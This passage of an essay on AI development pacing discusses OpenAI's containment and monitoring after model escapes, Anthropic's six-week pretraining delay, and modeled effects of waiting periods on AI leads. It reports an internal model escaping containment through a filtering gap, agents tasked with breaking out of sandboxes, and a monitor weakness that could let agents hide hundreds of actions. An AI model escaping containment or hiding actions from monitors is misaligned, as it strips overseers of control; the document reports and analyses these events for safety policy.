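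So the August restriction mostly moved work from one model to another. That may still have made OpenAI safer, because Astra was the most dangerous model. But researchers can use smaller models to develop training methods and apply them to a larger one later, so cutting Astra's computing power by 59.2% probably delayed its successors much less than one would expect from a cut that large. OpenAI concludes that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a company restricts one kind of work, and that people discussing the pace of AI should also consider where the computing power goes.

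OpenAI spent much of the time on containment. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity as it works. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run, which is a substantial and lasting alignment tax. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, and on August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

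These precautions didn't prevent another escape. On September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of its internet connections, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time, until October 1, so this pause lasted at most 11 days.

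During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. A pause of days can evidently be useful when a company knows what it is looking for, but 11 days seems much less likely to be enough to learn why models try to break out, or how to train them not to.

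OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Still, it had released GPT-6 Astra by early September and had the second-ranked public model in mid-November. The pauses show that a company can lose a few weeks and remain competitive, but not that it could lose six months.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic deliberately delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company had set a higher standard of alignment and security for these models and didn't yet meet it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

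One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose the pretense if that were true. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether it is, but METR's evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to compare the delay with the company's earlier plans.

A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This can matter as much as a delay. Suppose a company has 400 safety researchers. A six-week delay gives them about 46 extra researcher-years before the next model, and moving 50 of their colleagues to safety work for a year adds 50. Moving researchers can't fully replace a delay, because some experiments take months however many people work on them, and new safety researchers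 need time to learn. But a company can increase its safety work this way without first getting its rivals to slow down.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. It applies to any model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The rule covers only research on making future models more capable, so safety researchers could use the model at once and would have a two-week head start with the strongest model available. The benefit is modest but recurs with every new generation.

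### How much these delays slow AI

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate what each measure would do. Lifland reports the median results, which have wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | The wait stays in force throughout the acceleration of AI | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
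| 60–90 day wait | It begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months to the first milestone, and 3.5–5 months to the second |

Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low and calls the assumptions for the longest wait generous. A real law would probably start later and exempt small improvements, so it would give less time for technical work.

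The six weeks shrink to three days, probably because researchers keep improving their methods while the run waits. When it starts, they can train a better model than they could have trained in November, so the delay sets them back little. Anthropic's security staff still get six full weeks to protect the model before it exists, but by this estimate the rest of the world gets almost no extra time to prepare.

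A waiting period works better because it takes away the tool that speeds up the research. Suppose a new model would let a company do research *k* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *W* days, the company continues at the old speed, so it completes only 1/*k* of what it could have done with the new model. In this simplified picture, each new generation arrives later by:

*W* × (1 − 1/*k*)

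If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays the company by 7 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait delays the company by about 12.6 days. A waiting period therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, and more as recursive self-improvement speeds research up. The delays also add up over several generations of models, which may be why the AI Futures Project expects a longer delay to the later milestone.

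All these estimates depend on who obeys the rule. If Anthropic waits alone and a rival is three weeks behind, the rival could soon reach the same capabilities. Anthropic would then have used up much of its lead while barely delaying dangerous AI. A law that bound every American company would avoid this, as long as the wait didn't use up the American lead over China.

### When extra time is most useful

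Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to study. But by September 2026 he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and hoped for an extra year or two.

Capable models are also useful as research assistants. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. If safety researchers get the same help, a month of safety research in 2026 could produce much more than a month in 2023. But OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents can run more experiments, but people still have to decide which ones matter and whether to believe the results.

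Amodei's argument is strongest for alignment research, which benefits from having realistic examples of misbehavior. It is weaker for other kinds of preparation. A company didn't need a model like Astra to start building secure research environments, and engineers could have worked in 2023 on ways to verify an international agreement. OpenAI had to rebuild much of its security in a hurry in the summer of 2026, and the verification methods still aren't ready. An earlier slowdown might have helped with both if people had used the extra time to work on them.

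On Greenblatt's scale, Amodei is asking for the amount of time in Plan B. Lifland, who thinks the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI are vague, wants something closer to Plan A. They disagree about how hard alignment is, so evidence about delays can't settle their disagreement.

A company that has a lead faces a similar choice about when to use it. Suppose AI doubles the speed of safety research now and will quadruple it in a year. A three-month pause today would produce six months' worth of unaided research, and the same pause a year later would produce twelve months' worth. Later models are also more like the ones researchers ultimately have to make safe.

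The argument for saving the lead is good but risky to follow, because a rival may catch up or the models may become too capable to control before the company stops. It is also convenient for executives, who can keep racing now and promise to be careful later. Holden Karnofsky noticed the same temptation in 2023. A company that plans to pause late would be more believable if it stated in advance which capability would make it stop, and let outsiders check.

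The leading developer also shouldn't use up its whole lead before handing the research over to AI models. If a rival is only days behind at that point, those models will have no time to be careful with their own successors.

Poor security is a reason to slow down earlier, while rivals that steal or copy the leader's work would still slow down with it.

### Catching up after a pause

Time gained early can also disappear later, if chips and better methods pile up during the pause.

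Suppose a company normally advances one step a month. It pauses for six months, then advances two steps a month until it catches up with its original schedule at month 12. AGI arrives no later than it would have without the pause, but the company covers the last six steps in three months instead of six. Safety researchers gain time with weak models and lose time with strong ones, which by Amodei's reasoning is a bad trade.

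Full recovery is an extreme case, because researchers learn a lot by building models and watching people use them, which they can't do during a complete pause. The AI Futures Project's estimate for the pretraining delay comes close to full recovery because the project assumes other research continues. Stopping that research as well, as Lifland recommends, would leave developers with less new research to help them catch up.

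But Anthropic would be under strong pressure to catch up after a pause. It has to pay for tens of billions of dollars of computing within a year, whether or not it is training a model, and investors would expect it to make up for the money lost on idle chips. A pause is therefore more likely to produce lasting delay if the company agrees beforehand how to use its computing power, for example by giving it to safety researchers or serving customers, and if a limit on speed remains when training resumes.

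### What faster progress does to a lead

In November 2026 METR examined OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so this doesn't mean that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast. METR estimated from Anthropic's August figures that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

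Even if every developer only doubled its speed, the leader would have half as much time to spend on safety. A rival four months behind would need only two months to reach the leader's present capability, although the gap in capability would be the same. At seven times the speed, the rival would need about 17 days. Greenblatt's range of two to nine months for Plan C dates from October 2025, so a lead that was then at the lower end might now be a matter of weeks.

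The lead grows instead if only the leader speeds up. If its own models let it advance twice as fast while the rival continues at the old pace, a four-month lead becomes 16 months within a year. The leader could then delay for a long time and stay ahead, if it was still willing to. This is the optimistic case for Plan C, but people who fear a decisive strategic advantage want to avoid it.

Faster progress also makes each month of safety work harder, because models change more in that month. AI assistance could compensate if it sped up safety research as much as capabilities research, but some safety work still happens at human speed, such as METR and Redwood Research's three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that agents could have used one of the weaknesses the two groups found to hide hundreds of actions, and that the groups hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes. During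 a three-week test, a developer moving twice as fast makes as much progress as it used to make in six weeks.

Laws and treaties are slower still. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months after December 2026. A treaty that took two years to negotiate would come too late to affect that work, even if it later provided ten more years for technical work. Fixed waiting periods are more reliable when progress accelerates, because the length of a 60-day wait doesn't depend on how fast the models improve.

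The table below compares the strategies, using Greenblatt's scale for the longest gains and Lifland's estimates for the specific delays.

| Strategy | Time gained | Who bears the cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a careful developer that spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months, but only weeks with the public leads of autumn 2026 | The careful developer and its investors | Getting ahead, then being willing to stop |
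| Change a leading developer's values | Almost none at first, but more staff and computing power for safety | The developer's capabilities research | Leaders who stay committed under pressure |
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days | The company that delays | How much other research continues |
| Adopt a 14-day wait voluntarily | 2–4 weeks | The company that waits | Keeping the rule as AI accelerates, and rivals not overtaking |
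| Slow foreign rivals so that domestic companies can wait | 1–3 years if the government secures a lead that long | Foreign developers and chip sellers, then domestic developers | Strict enforcement, and domestic companies using the lead for safety |
| Require a 60–90 day wait by law | 2–5 months | All American frontier developers | An early start, few exemptions and a sufficient lead over China |
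| Slow all developers by international agreement | About 10 years | Developers everywhere, and people who wait longer for AI's benefits | China's participation and reliable verification |
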